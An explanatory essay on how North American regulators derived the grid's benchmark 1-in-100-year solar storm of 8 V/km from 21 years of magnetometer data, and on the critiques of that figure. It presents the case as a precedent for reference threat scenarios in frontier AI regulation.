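# Setting a reference threat scenario for frontier AI regulation: the precedent of the power grid's benchmark solar storm

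## Reference scenarios in regulation, and what a solar storm does to a power grid

A reference scenario is a defined event or attack that a regulated system must demonstrably withstand, such as a flood of a stated height or a group of armed intruders of a stated size. Regulators write such scenarios because nobody can build a safeguard against danger in general; the builders of a sea wall, for example, need to know how high to make it. Choosing a scenario is hard because the events that matter most are rare, and the worst may have happened before anyone had instruments to measure it, or may be still to come.

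North American electricity regulators faced this problem in the 2010s, when they had to decide how strong a solar storm the power grid should survive. They chose a storm of a size that recurs about once in a hundred years, and estimated that size from 21 years of magnetic records. Their decision is a useful precedent for anyone who has to write a reference scenario from little evidence. That may come to include regulators of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

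Engineers use the wider term "design basis" for all the conditions that a facility's builders must design for, including reference scenarios. Under the US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* definition, the numbers in a design basis may come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of a postulated accident, which need not have happened anywhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* likewise defines a design-basis accident as a postulated accident that a nuclear plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health.

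### Three ways to choose the event

One way to set a reference scenario is to decide, as a matter of policy, how rare the event should be, and then use statistics to estimate its size. The US government did this in the 1960s, when it built its flood insurance programme around the flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. According to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, 1% seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. The British nuclear regulator uses a much rarer event, and has plants designed for natural hazards with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year, according to the engineering consultancy FNC (2020).

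A regulator can also start from the worst event on record. Under the US Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, designers had to consider the most severe earthquake, flood or tsunami reported for the site and its surroundings. They then had to add a margin, because historical data are sparse and inaccurate and cover a short period. This method needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on how long people near the site have kept records, and the criteria give no formula for the margin.

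The remaining method is expert judgement of a credible worst case. British officials use the phrase "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the health security agency UKHSA explains as the worst plausible form of a risk rather than the most likely one. For solar storms, the scenario is an event roughly the size of the great storm of 1859, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). An older edition of the risk register, the Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather*, adds a duration of one to two weeks. A panel of scientists provides the detailed numbers, and Hapgood, Horne and Angling set out the current ones on its behalf in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026).

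These methods overlap in practice. The British panel focuses mostly on 1-in-100-year conditions, and the storm of 1859 is itself an example of a worst event on record. A return-period figure is easier to challenge than a judged worst case because anyone with the data can recalculate it, whereas a critic of a judged worst case can do little more than disagree with the experts.

### Return periods and short records

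A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. If the return period is *T* years and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*. A 100-year event therefore has a 1% chance of occurring in a single year, 9.6% in ten years, 26% in 30 years and 63% in a century. There is more than a one-in-three chance that a given century passes without one. The gaps between events are also irregular. USGS found that floods of the ten-year size on the Embarras River in Illinois had come anywhere from 4 to 28 years apart.

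Nobody knows the exact size of the 100-year event, so statisticians give their estimate with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in, say, 90% of repeated samples. USGS's *100-Year Flood* (2010) estimates the 100-year flood of the Big Piney River in Missouri at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% interval from 36,600 to 56,400. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which is common with extremes and awkward for a regulator because larger floods do more damage. More data can also change the estimate greatly. For the Cedar River in Iowa, the 100-year flood calculated from the first 20 years of records (1903 to 1922), about as many years as the grid regulators had, differs greatly from the one calculated from the full record to 2008.

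A confidence interval also depends on the analyst having fitted the right kind of curve. Estimating a 100-year storm from two decades of data requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger, in a range with few or no observations. Under a power law, each doubling of strength makes storms rarer by the same factor. Under a lognormal curve, that factor grows with strength, so giant storms become rarer faster. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, used both curves to estimate the probability of a storm at least as large as the 1859 one within ten years. The power law gave 10.3% and the lognormal curve 3.0%, which correspond to return periods of roughly 90 and 330 years. The 95% intervals (0.9 to 18.7% and 0.6 to 9.0%) overlap so much that one can hardly tell from the numbers alone which estimate is closer to the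 truth.

The choice has affected news coverage. Riley's earlier estimate of a 12% chance per decade led to a headline about a one-in-eight chance of a catastrophic "megastorm" by 2020. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, later objected that the calculation had assumed the fat-tailed power law to begin with.

### From the sun to the transformer

A solar storm begins when the sun throws out a cloud of charged particles. A cloud heading for the earth arrives 17 to 96 hours later, according to the primer in *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016), the order in which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the grid's storm standard. The cloud disturbs electric currents high above the ground, and the magnetic field at the surface starts to change quickly. This is called a geomagnetic disturbance, or GMD. Scientists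 measure the rate of change in nanotesla (nT) per minute. The worst case that Hapgood and colleagues give for Britain is 5,000 nT per minute, compared with a total background field of about 50,000 nT.

A changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground, called the geoelectric field, which engineers measure in volts per kilometre (V/km). Even in a storm it is usually only a few volts per kilometre, which hardly matters over a short wire but adds up over a long one. *The Impact of the May 1921 Superstorm on American Telecommunication Systems* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 5 V/km field, which amounts to 500 volts along a 100 km line. High-voltage lines run for hundreds of kilometres between earthed transformers. The geoelectric field drives a current, called a geomagnetically induced current (GIC), up through one transformer's earth connection, along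 the line and down through another's.

Transformers work on alternating current, which in North America completes 60 cycles a second. A GIC changes over seconds and minutes, so it acts on a transformer practically as direct current. It shifts the iron core's magnetisation in one direction, so that during half of every cycle the core cannot carry any more magnetic flux. Engineers call this half-cycle saturation, and it causes two kinds of harm.

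Voltage collapse is the faster of the two. A saturated transformer draws much more reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains magnetic fields. Operators must keep reactive power in balance to hold voltage up. The transformer also sends distorted current (harmonics) into the network, which can make protective equipment disconnect healthy lines. All this takes a few seconds at most. When many transformers saturate together, voltage sags across a region and the grid can fail in a cascade.

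The slower harm is overheating. Flux that the core cannot hold leaks into the transformer's windings and steel parts and heats them. NERC, the body that writes the grid's reliability standards, put the time constants for this heating at 5 to 20 minutes in the white paper behind the grid's reference storm, *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016). The damage therefore depends on how the storm rises and falls as well as on its peak. Voltage collapse depends on the field over hundreds of kilometres, whereas a single transformer can overheat in a local peak where the field is two or three times as strong as in the surrounding area. Much of the later argument over the grid standard started from the need to cover both harms with a single number for the storm.

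The danger depends a good deal on location. The disturbance is usually strongest near the magnetic poles, and in NERC's planning factors the geoelectric field at 40° of geomagnetic latitude (latitude relative to the magnetic poles) is a tenth of that at 60°. The electric field at the surface is also higher over resistive rock, because the changing magnetic field penetrates deeper there. In ground that conducts well, currents near the surface largely cancel the changing field. Both factors raise the danger in Québec, a northern province on a huge shield of resistive rock, and Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm* also cites the utility's very long transmission lines.

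### The storms of 1859, 1921 and 1989

Most arguments about how bad a solar storm can get rely on the same three events, and the quality of the measurements varies widely among them.

The storm of September 1859 is named after Richard Carrington, the British astronomer who saw the solar flare that preceded it. Telegraph operators reported sparks, fires and electric shocks (USGS, 2025), but there were no power grids to damage. No instrument record of the storm allows a direct calculation of the geoelectric field, and NERC dates high-fidelity magnetic recording only from the 1980s. Researchers have reconstructed the storm's strength on Dst, an hourly index of how far a storm weakens the magnetic field at low latitudes, with more negative values for stronger storms. Love and colleagues cite an estimate of −964 nT for 1859. Dst is useful for comparing old storms, but it does not correspond directly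 to GIC, because it is an hourly average from observatories far from the auroral zone, while transformers respond to changes over seconds and minutes in the ground beneath them.

The storm of 13–16 May 1921 reached about the same intensity. *Intensity and impact of the New York Railroad superstorm of May 1921* (Love, Hayakawa and Cliver, 2019) puts its Dst at −907 nT, give or take 132. Its effects are better documented. From newspapers and trade journals, Love and colleagues collected 38 cases of damage to North American telegraph and telephone equipment and a single case on a power grid, in Minnesota. There were seven fires, one of them only possibly caused by the storm, and the railway station at Brewster, New York, burned down. The magnetic record is poorer, because the field swung so violently that the traces from the Cheltenham observatory in Maryland are incomplete. One influential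 estimate of how fast the field changed comes from a single measurement of earth currents on a Swedish railway circuit, which its author scaled up linearly from a smaller storm in 1982. Hapgood and colleagues acknowledge this, and also support their worst case with a statistical analysis of digital records from 1982 to 2010.

In March 1989, a solar storm knocked out Québec's power grid. Hydro-Québec's operators had been dealing with voltage fluctuations since the 12th. At 2:44 the next morning, the magnetic field changed suddenly, protection systems tripped, and the grid went down in less than a minute. The outage lasted more than nine hours. A company statement from that week, reproduced in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*, says the storm tripped five lines from the James Bay dams and cut off 9,450 megawatts when customers were drawing about 21,350.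 *Magnetic storms and induction hazards* (2014) puts the number of people without power at about 9 million; other accounts say 6 million. The storm also damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey by overheating it. A chronology from the US National Academies places that damage in a later phase of the storm, after Québec had lost power.

Observatories recorded the 1989 storm properly, including one at Ottawa whose ten-second data NERC later used, but the geoelectric fields quoted for it are mostly calculated. *Mapping a magnetic superstorm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) calculated them for the United States three decades later. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which combines magnetometer records with surveys of ground conductivity. Grid problems in 1989 occurred where the ground was resistive and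 the calculated fields were intense, which is decent evidence that the physics is right.

The 1989 storm was much weaker than the other two, though, with a Dst of −594 nT. Love and colleagues estimate that a storm of that size occurs about once every four solar cycles, or roughly 44 years. NERC, working from an earlier analysis, gave a range of 30 to 100 years for a storm the size of 1989's and 70 to 600 years for one the size of 1859's. A 100-year storm would therefore probably fall between the 1989 storm, which scientists measured well, and the 1859 storm, which they hardly measured at all.

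### Who sets the standard

Two bodies were responsible for defining that storm. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a not-for-profit organisation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of Baja California, which serves more than 334 million people. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC in the United States. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC certifies NERC as the standard-setter, approves its standards, and can order it to change them. Once FERC approves a standard, it is mandatory, and either body can enforce it.

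In May 2013 FERC ordered NERC to deal with solar storms in two stages. Grid operators would first adopt operating procedures for a storm. They would later have to assess their systems against a "benchmark" storm and, if they found a weakness, make a plan that went beyond procedures and training. FERC left NERC to propose the benchmark's severity, and NERC proposed a 1-in-100-year storm with a peak electric field of 8 V/km before local adjustment.

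Regulators of frontier AI face a similar problem with less data. A rule that a model's safeguards must hold against misuse or theft has to assume some level of attack, but there is no AI counterpart to even two decades of magnetometer readings. Unlike solar storms, attackers also study the defences and change their methods. British risk planners already use scenarios for related threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that in July 2026 the government added scenarios for cyber attacks on water infrastructure, digital infrastructure and police systems.

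## How the grid's 1-in-100-year storm was calculated

FERC's *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013), commonly called Order 779, left NERC to choose the strength of the benchmark storm. Some of the organisations that filed the 62 comments had asked for a figure, but they didn't agree on one. ITC, a transmission company, offered a 1-in-100-year storm as an example. EIS wanted twice the largest expected storm, as a safety margin, because the science was inexact. Others thought any benchmark would be problematic while there was no consensus on the storm. There was also disagreement about what a severe storm would do. NERC's own 2012 report gave voltage collapse as the worst outcome to expect, while a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicted permanent damage to transformers. FERC reasoned that even the milder outcome, a widespread blackout from voltage collapse,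 was bad enough to justify a rule.

NERC needed a definition of the benchmark storm that it could defend on technical grounds. The definition might cover how fast the magnetic field changes, how long the storm lasts, how large an area it affects and how its intensity varies with latitude.

FERC also used the benchmark to limit utilities' duties. Some commenters feared that a utility would be liable for any blackout, however extreme the storm. FERC replied that utilities should not have to assess storms more severe than the benchmark, and that the standard should not impose "strict liability" for a storm of unforeseen severity. This gave the industry a direct interest in keeping the benchmark low, although a lower benchmark would also mean less protection for the public.

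Seven of the eight members of NERC's drafting team came from utilities and grid operators, and the eighth, Antti Pulkkinen, came from NASA. Others helped with the science. *Establishing the Geomagnetic Disturbance Benchmark Event for Evaluation of the Space Weather* (Pulkkinen, Bernabeu and Eichner, 2014) described the storm scenarios as a collaboration between researchers and grid operators. Bernabeu worked for the utility Dominion and Eichner for the reinsurer Munich Re. The team had 18 months from July 2013, and NERC filed the standard in January 2015, one day before the deadline.

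### Why 100 years

Statistics can help estimate the size of a 100-year storm, but they cannot determine whether 100 years is the right return period. NERC argues briefly that a 100-year magnetic storm is a conservative basis for design and is consistent with existing practice, since power companies already design transmission lines for the wind and ice loads of a 50-year storm. The figure was also familiar because, as FERC noted in Order 779, a NERC task force was already working on reference storms that it defined as the most severe in 100 years.

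Over 40 years, a line has about a 55% chance of meeting at least one 50-year storm and a 33% chance of at least one 100-year storm. The comparison with wind and ice is reasonable evidence of how much risk the industry already accepts, but weaker evidence of how much risk the grid should run, because that also depends on the consequences. Ice brings down lines in one region, whereas a magnetic storm can affect a whole continent. One could therefore argue that the benchmark magnetic storm should be much rarer than the ice storm, perhaps closer to the 1-in-10,000-year hazards that British nuclear plants must withstand. NERC's white paper on the benchmark acknowledges that the choice of event should reflect consequences as well as probability, but it does not compare the costs of a 100-year storm with those of a rarer one.

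### From magnetic records to electric fields

NERC then needed a record from which to estimate the storm. The Dst index covers storms from before 1980, but NERC used it only to place the 100-year storm between those of 1989 and 1859 in intensity. The index is a poor guide to the currents in a power grid, and it doesn't show how the electric field varies across a region. NERC also couldn't base the estimate on the 1859 storm, because there wasn't enough data on its electric field.

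The team instead used data from January 1993 to December 2013 from the IMAGE magnetometers, a chain of instruments in northern Europe that record the magnetic field every ten seconds. These instruments measure what matters to the grid much better, but the record is short and contains none of the three great storms of 1859, 1921 and 1989. Its strongest fields come from the October 2003 storm, which was much weaker than the 1989 storm on the Dst index.

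Magnetometers measure only the magnetic field, so the team calculated the electric field in the ground with the plane wave method. This method treats the disturbance as a uniform wave that travels straight down into flat layers of rock. The resistivity of the layers determines the surface impedance, which is how large an electric field a magnetic change of a given size and frequency produces. Combining the impedance with the magnetic record gives the electric field at ten-second intervals. North–south magnetic changes produce the east–west electric field, and east–west changes produce the north–south one.

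The team used a five-layer model of Québec's rock. Resistivity is 20,000 ohm-metres in the top 15 km and 3 ohm-metres below 350 km. The calculated fields are therefore those that storms over northern Europe would have produced in Québec. Combining European storms with Québec rock is reasonable because the magnetic changes come mainly from currents high above the ground and are roughly the same over different kinds of rock. NERC chose Québec for its resistive ground and because geologists understand its structure relatively well.

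Real rock does not lie in the perfectly flat layers that the models assume. Pulkkinen (2020) defended this simplification in *Benchmark GMD*, his slides for FERC's technical conference of March 2016. Researchers had used such models for decades, and the slides show modelled currents that closely follow measured ones. He added that the method needs an accurate layered equivalent of the local ground.

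### Averaging over 500 km

The electric field in a storm varies greatly from place to place. Pulkkinen mapped one moment when the calculated field reached 5.68 V/km at a single station but averaged about 1.5 V/km across that station's group.

Before doing any statistics, NERC averaged the field within each of four groups of stations, each spanning a square about 500 km wide. The current in a power line depends on the field added up along its whole length, so a peak 100 km across has a limited effect on a large network. Most earlier studies had estimated extremes for single stations. NERC thought that applying these figures to a whole region would give "unduly pessimistic" results for voltage collapse.

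The team tested this on a model of part of the North American grid, 500 km by 500 km, divided into 25 squares. For each square in turn, it multiplied the field there by 2.5 and calculated the currents throughout the network. If the general field were 8 V/km, the intensified square would have 20 V/km, but the average over all 25 would rise by only 6%, to about 8.5 V/km. In each run, the current changed by more than 10 amps per phase in a few transformers and stayed about the same in the rest. NERC concluded that local peaks needed no further attention in network studies.

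That is a good argument about voltage collapse, but it does not apply to a transformer directly under the peak. FERC later ordered a change, which led NERC to define a second storm in its *Supplemental GMD Event Description* (2017).

### The first estimate, by eye

The team first estimated the 100-year field by extending curves on a graph by eye. For each group of stations, it counted how often the averaged field took each value, converted the counts to a rate per 100 years, and plotted the rates as a curve. The 100-year field is the strength at which the curve falls to one ten-second interval per century, out of about 316 million. That point is far beyond the range of the data. The extended curves gave an estimate of 3 to 8 V/km.

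The 8 V/km in the standard is the top of that range. The figure already appeared in the draft white paper of 14 April 2014, included in NERC's *Conference Call Agenda* (2014). That draft also contains the visual range and the comparison with wind and ice, but no extreme value analysis. Ten days later, the slides for an industry webinar, NERC's *Draft TPL-007-1* (2014), gave the range as 3–8 V/km and added "8 V/km to be conservative".

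NERC's white paper of May 2016 contains the extreme value analysis and gives its purpose as "to rigorously support the extrapolation estimates". The team had therefore published its number before the formal statistics, which served as a check on a choice already made. Such a check can still be informative, provided it could have failed to support the number.

### The extreme value analysis

The team applied two standard methods to the largest field of each day. One fits a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to the highest value in each year, so 21 years of records give 21 data points. The other, peaks over threshold (POT), uses every separate peak above a chosen level, here 1 V/km. The fitted parameters suggest about seven such peaks a year, or roughly 150 in all.

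A threshold that is too low lets ordinary days distort the estimate of the extremes, and one that is too high leaves too few peaks to analyse. NERC chose the lowest threshold above which the fitted parameters stayed nearly constant. It also grouped neighbouring values above the threshold so that one storm would not count as several independent events.

In the GEV method, the 100-year field is

*E*₁₀₀ = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln 0.99)^(−ξ) − 1]

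where μ describes the level of a typical yearly maximum, σ describes how much the maxima vary, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a fat tail that behaves like a power law, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that there is a largest possible storm. NERC's simplest fit has μ = 1.45, σ = 0.43 and ξ = 0.03, which gives 3.57 V/km.

The standard error of ξ is 0.20, several times the estimate. With the other two parameters unchanged, the 100-year field rises to 5.0 V/km if ξ is one standard error higher and to 7.7 V/km if it is two standard errors higher. The 100-year field depends heavily on the shape of the tail, and twenty-one yearly maxima contain very little information about it.

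Both methods also assume that all the observations come from the same distribution, but large storms are more common near the peak of the sun's 11-year cycle. The team therefore fitted each method a second time with a parameter that rises and falls over 11 years. This parameter was μ for GEV and the typical amount by which a peak exceeds 1 V/km for POT. In the fitted POT model, that amount is almost four times as large at the top of the cycle as at the bottom. The evidence for a cycle was strong in both cases, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.000037.

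This produced four estimates of the 100-year field:

| Model | Solar cycle included | Central estimate (V/km) | 95% interval (V/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEV, yearly maxima | No | 3.57 | 2.71–10.26 |
| GEV, yearly maxima | Yes | 4.0 | 2.92–12.33 |
| POT, peaks above 1 V/km | No | 3.4 | 2.72–5.64 |
| POT, peaks above 1 V/km | Yes | 3.72 | 3.02–5.77 |

The intervals in the table come from a technique called profile likelihood. It takes each possible value of the 100-year field in turn, adjusts the other parameters to fit the data as well as they can, and keeps the values for which the fit is not much worse than the best one. The resulting interval can extend further upwards than downwards, as it should here. NERC also calculated symmetric intervals with a simpler technique, the delta method, but preferred profile likelihood because the delta method can be poor for long return periods. (The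 delta interval printed for the GEV model with a solar cycle is the same as the one for the corresponding POT model and is not centred on 4.0, so it is probably a copying error.)

The four central estimates are close together, but the upper limits differ by more than a factor of two. A regulator planning for the upper limit could have used the same 21 years of data to justify any value from about 6 to about 12 V/km.

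NERC preferred the POT model with a solar cycle, whose upper limit is 5.77 V/km. It rejected both models without a cycle because the data clearly contradict their assumptions, and it preferred POT to GEV because POT makes better use of the measurements. These are standard reasons, and NERC did not simply take the lowest limit, since the POT model without a cycle has a lower one of 5.64 V/km. The extra data also made the estimate of ξ more precise, with a standard error of 0.08 in the preferred model compared with 0.23 in the GEV model with a cycle.

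Most of those extra data are moderate peaks, though, so they narrow the interval for a 100-year storm only if the curve that fits moderate storms also fits giant ones. The record contains no giant storm to test this. Backhaus (2020), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also objected that the team's sampling had counted mid-sized fields too often and so biased the extrapolation downwards. The yearly maxima alone do not rule out 10 V/km.

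### From 5.77 to 8

None of the models gives 8 V/km as its estimate. The figure is a little over twice the central estimate of NERC's preferred model and 39% above that model's upper limit. NERC concludes only that the analysis is "consistent with" the choice of 8 V/km, but it is less careful elsewhere. The white paper says the statistical analysis "resulted in" a conservative peak of about 8 V/km, and the webinar slides call 8 V/km a "statistically-determined" 1-in-100-year peak.

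The 8 V/km figure is better understood as a deliberately cautious choice than as the best estimate of a 100-year storm, though a planner who read only those phrases would assume it was the best estimate. The team chose it from the top of the visual range, then compared it with a formal calculation and found it high enough. If the preferred model is right, an averaged field that strong occurs far less often than once in 100 years.

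Some caution was warranted because the preferred model's interval does not account for the possibility that the tail is wrong, the model of the ground is inaccurate, or the two decades of data were unusually quiet. The gap between 5.77 and 8 V/km has to cover all three. NERC does not estimate how large these errors might be, so it is hard to know whether the margin is generous. Under either GEV model, 8 V/km is well inside the 95% interval.

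Pulkkinen told FERC's conference that the visual and statistical estimates "agree very well". They broadly do, but both rely on the same instruments, the same years and the same model of the ground. Their agreement is evidence that the team extended the curves sensibly, but it is little help in judging whether 1993 to 2013 was a typical period.

### The benchmark's four elements

A single field strength would have been little use to utilities spread from Florida to northern Canada. In Order 779, FERC asked for uniform criteria, such as location and geology, whose values would differ for each utility. NERC met this request by defining the storm at one reference location and providing factors to convert its field strength for other locations.

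The benchmark has four elements. The first is a peak electric field of 8 V/km, set for 60° geomagnetic latitude and Québec's rock. Two factors adjust that peak for other places: α reduces it further south, and β accounts for local rock. The fourth element is a record of how the magnetic field rises and falls during the storm. NERC's *TPL-007-1* (2014), the first public draft of the standard, includes all four in an attachment to the rule itself, which would make them binding on utilities once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it. The commission did so in September 2016, and NERC kept the benchmark event in a later version, TPL-007-4.

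A utility calculates its local peak field in volts per kilometre as

*E* = 8 × α × β

α = 0.001 × exp(0.115 × *L*)

where *L* is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees. The factor α cannot go below 0.1 or above 1. It falls by about 11% for each degree further south and halves roughly every six degrees. In NERC's webinar slides, α is 1.0 for Winnipeg and Juneau, 0.3 for New York and St Louis, and 0.1 for New Orleans and Tucson. On ground like Québec's, those values would mean peak fields of 8, 2.4 and 0.8 V/km.

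The white paper works through an example for a utility at 45.5° geographic latitude, which in that case corresponds to 55° geomagnetic latitude. The formula gives α = 0.56. If the ground is like Québec's, β is 1.0 and the peak field is 8 × 0.56 × 1.0, or about 4.5 V/km. If the ground conducts less well and β is 1.17, the highest value in NERC's table, the peak is about 5.2 V/km.

NERC derived α from worldwide observations of every major storm since the late 1980s. In extreme storms, the zone of intense disturbance expands from the polar regions towards the equator. According to Pulkkinen, this expansion stopped between 40° and 60° of geomagnetic latitude in every extreme storm since the 1980s. α therefore rests on the assumption that the expansion would also stop there in a 100-year storm. Backhaus, however, argued that the field varies differently with latitude in more severe storms.

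The ground factor β is the peak field that the benchmark storm would produce in local rock, divided by the 8 V/km it would produce in Québec's rock. It ranges from 0.21 to 1.17 in NERC's table, so peak fields can differ more than fivefold between two utilities at the same latitude. Giving these values to two decimal places overstates their certainty. The draft of April 2014 warned that field measurements had not necessarily validated the US ground models. The 2016 white paper omits the warning and says that the models come from published information on the USGS website, though it still describes the formula as an approximation. NERC recommends that utilities with sound models of their own ground use those instead. A utility with no ground model should use the highest β among neighbouring regions, or another value that it can justify technically.

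For the time profile, NERC used the Ottawa observatory's magnetic record of 13–14 March 1989. Ottawa is at 55° geomagnetic latitude, so NERC scaled the record up to represent 60°, where it produces a peak of exactly 8 V/km on Québec's rock. The data used to set the peak do not include the 1989 storm, so that storm contributes only the shape of the benchmark over time.

The profile matters because transformer heating depends on how long the field stays near its peak. To compare profiles, the team scaled several storms to the same peak field and calculated the transformer temperatures each would cause. One comparison included 33,000 thermal assessments and covered every possible orientation of the power lines. The Ottawa record was a conservative choice compared with records of the October 2003 storm from observatories in Finland and Japan.

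Planners do not need the profile for voltage calculations, because NERC makes the slightly pessimistic assumption that saturation affects reactive power immediately. They apply the peak field to a model of their network. A real storm's field can point in any direction, and a line running along the field carries more current than one running across it, so NERC's method allows for a peak in any direction.

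## The dispute over the extrapolation, and the second storm that came of it

In May 2015, four months after NERC filed its standard, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed to approve it but to order a change so that the benchmark would no longer depend on averaged data alone. Utilities might, for example, assess their systems at both 8 V/km and 20 V/km, then use engineering judgement to choose a level of protection between the two. Most of the industry objected that 20 V/km was unrealistic, while the benchmark's harshest critics wanted a single, higher figure instead.

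The figure mattered because utilities had to check a transformer for overheating only if it would carry at least 75 amps per phase in the benchmark storm. Popik, Baker and Harris (2017), in *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances*, collected results from utilities' own models. In the PJM grid, which runs from Illinois to New Jersey, two of about 560 extra-high-voltage transformers would need the check. Central Maine Power would have to check one of 15, or eight if the benchmark were 20 V/km. The three men wrote for the Foundation for Resilient Societies, a non-profit that wanted stronger protection. They sent their comments to FERC in 2015, and a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks republished them two years later.

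### Averaging and local peaks

The 20 V/km figure came from scientists and engineers who later worked on the benchmark. Pulkkinen, Bernabeu, Eichner and two colleagues published it in 2012, and NERC cited it that year in an interim report on solar storms. The five had extended curves for single magnetometer stations by eye, and NERC's team later did much the same for averaged fields. Much of the drop from 20 to 8 V/km therefore came from averaging.

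NERC repeated to FERC its argument about regional voltage collapse, and said that 20 V/km would consistently overestimate a 100-year storm. The utilities' trade associations agreed, writing that a peak covers a small area and weakens quickly with distance, so planning for it everywhere would cost customers money and do little for reliability. The Canadian Electricity Association added that the 20 V/km figure appeared in only one publication.

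These are good reasons not to apply a local peak to a whole region, as FERC accepted, but they do not show that 500 km is the right width for the average. NERC said it had based the width on transmission systems and patterns in magnetic observations, and it cited a peer-reviewed paper that Pulkkinen and others had published in June 2015. FERC found that the paper repeated NERC's existing reasons and described the choice of 500 km as "subjective". Pulkkinen and his co-authors also wrote that nobody had studied the extremes of regional fields statistically before, and that their work was only a beginning. A smaller square around a peak has a higher average, so it would produce a stronger benchmark storm.

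Popik and colleagues argued that the peaks were not local. They showed currents peaking at the same moment in three transformers up to 580 km apart. Calculated fields at Ottawa and St John's, 1,760 km apart, also peaked together in storms in 1991, 2000 and 2001. This is evidence that a storm can strengthen the field across much of a continent at once, though not that the field is equally strong everywhere. On Pulkkinen's map, the field at one station was nearly four times the average of its group at a single moment.

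They also compared NERC's method to designing a crash test around the average speed on all roads, even though people die on the fast ones. The comparison fits the overheating of a single transformer better than it fits voltage collapse.

NERC's earlier estimates also lent some support to the foundation's case. In February 2013 a NERC committee of space weather scientists had a preliminary estimate of 30 to 40 V/km for the reference storm, but by July a NERC presentation gave a range of 5 to 20 V/km. Popik and colleagues concluded that FERC had given the industry an incentive to choose a storm weak enough to spare its transformers. They also describe 8 V/km as a later increase from 5.77 V/km, but NERC's draft of April 2014 already contains the higher figure. The incentive was real, but a preliminary estimate is not necessarily better than a later one. NERC had also used public data and described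 its method, so other people could redo the calculation.

### What counts as one event

*Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1* (Rivera and Backhaus, 2015), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used the same network of European magnetometers and the same model of Québec's rock as NERC, but objected to how NERC had drawn its curves. NERC had counted every ten-second reading separately, so each surge in the field added many readings at lower strengths and only one or two at its peak. The extra low readings make the curve fall too steeply, and extending it therefore underestimates the strongest fields.

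Rivera and Backhaus therefore counted peaks instead of readings. At the station they used as an example, readings more than about two minutes apart were no longer closely correlated. They counted a reading as an event only if it was the highest within two minutes on either side. For each of eight stations they then fitted a power law to the strongest events and found the 100-year field from

P(*E* > *E*₁₀₀) = τ / *T*

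where the left side is the probability that an event is stronger than *E*₁₀₀, τ is two minutes and *T* is 100 years. The right side is about one in 26 million. The results ranged from 8.4 V/km at Tartu in Estonia to 16.6 V/km at Nurmijärvi in Finland, with a mean of 13.2.

Rivera and Backhaus compared these figures directly with NERC's 8 V/km, which makes the benchmark look about 40% too low. The comparison is misleading because 13.2 V/km is the field at a single station, while 8 V/km is an average over a 500 km square. The Los Alamos figure is also a central estimate, whereas NERC's is deliberately cautious.

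The Los Alamos method also has problems, several of which reviewers raised in an exchange that Rivera and Backhaus printed as an appendix. Pascal Van Hentenryck of Brown University asked how much the answer depended on the two-minute rule. Rivera and Backhaus tried intervals from ten seconds to a day and found that the 100-year field kept rising as the interval lengthened, which they acknowledged showed "an incompleteness in our approach". They kept two minutes because the strongest surges lasted about a minute on average. Another reviewer asked why they had not used extreme value distributions. They replied that they had followed NERC's approach of extending the tail, and that future work should use extreme value analysis.

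The formula also assumes one event every two minutes, but the definition only guarantees that events are at least two minutes apart. If they are further apart on average, a century contains fewer of them and the true 100-year field is lower than the estimate. The fat tail of the power law raises the estimate too.

The objection about counting is still good against the curves that NERC extended by eye, but it is much weaker against NERC's extreme value analysis, which started from daily maxima.

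### How fast the field weakens towards the south

The third objection was to α, the factor that reduces the benchmark for places further from the magnetic pole. NERC took this factor from a study of 12 large storms. Rivera and Backhaus reproduced the result with a worldwide set of magnetometers, but noted that almost any curve rising with latitude would fit because the data were so scattered.

They were more concerned that strong storms might not behave like weaker ones. The strongest disturbances occur beneath the auroral electrojet, a current that flows high above the ground at about 60° geomagnetic latitude. In a severe storm it moves towards the equator. To see whether this mattered, they sorted the 122 largest storms from 1980 to 2011 by Dst and averaged the fastest change in the magnetic field at each latitude.

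For the 94 weakest storms, NERC's formula generally predicted too much disturbance, and for the next 19 it was about right. Only nine storms had a Dst below −300 nT. In seven of these, the disturbance at 52°, roughly the latitude of New York, averaged twice what the formula predicts. In the two strongest, including the 1989 storm, it was 2.5 to 3.2 times the prediction. Rivera and Backhaus set those two aside as too few to rely on and suggested doubling the field at middle latitudes. At 52°, on ground like Québec's, that would raise the benchmark from about 3.2 to 6.3 V/km.

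Nine storms are too few to determine the size of the correction, but they are better evidence of its direction, because the discrepancy grew with storm strength and there is a physical reason to expect this. A 100-year storm would also be stronger than almost every storm in the sample.

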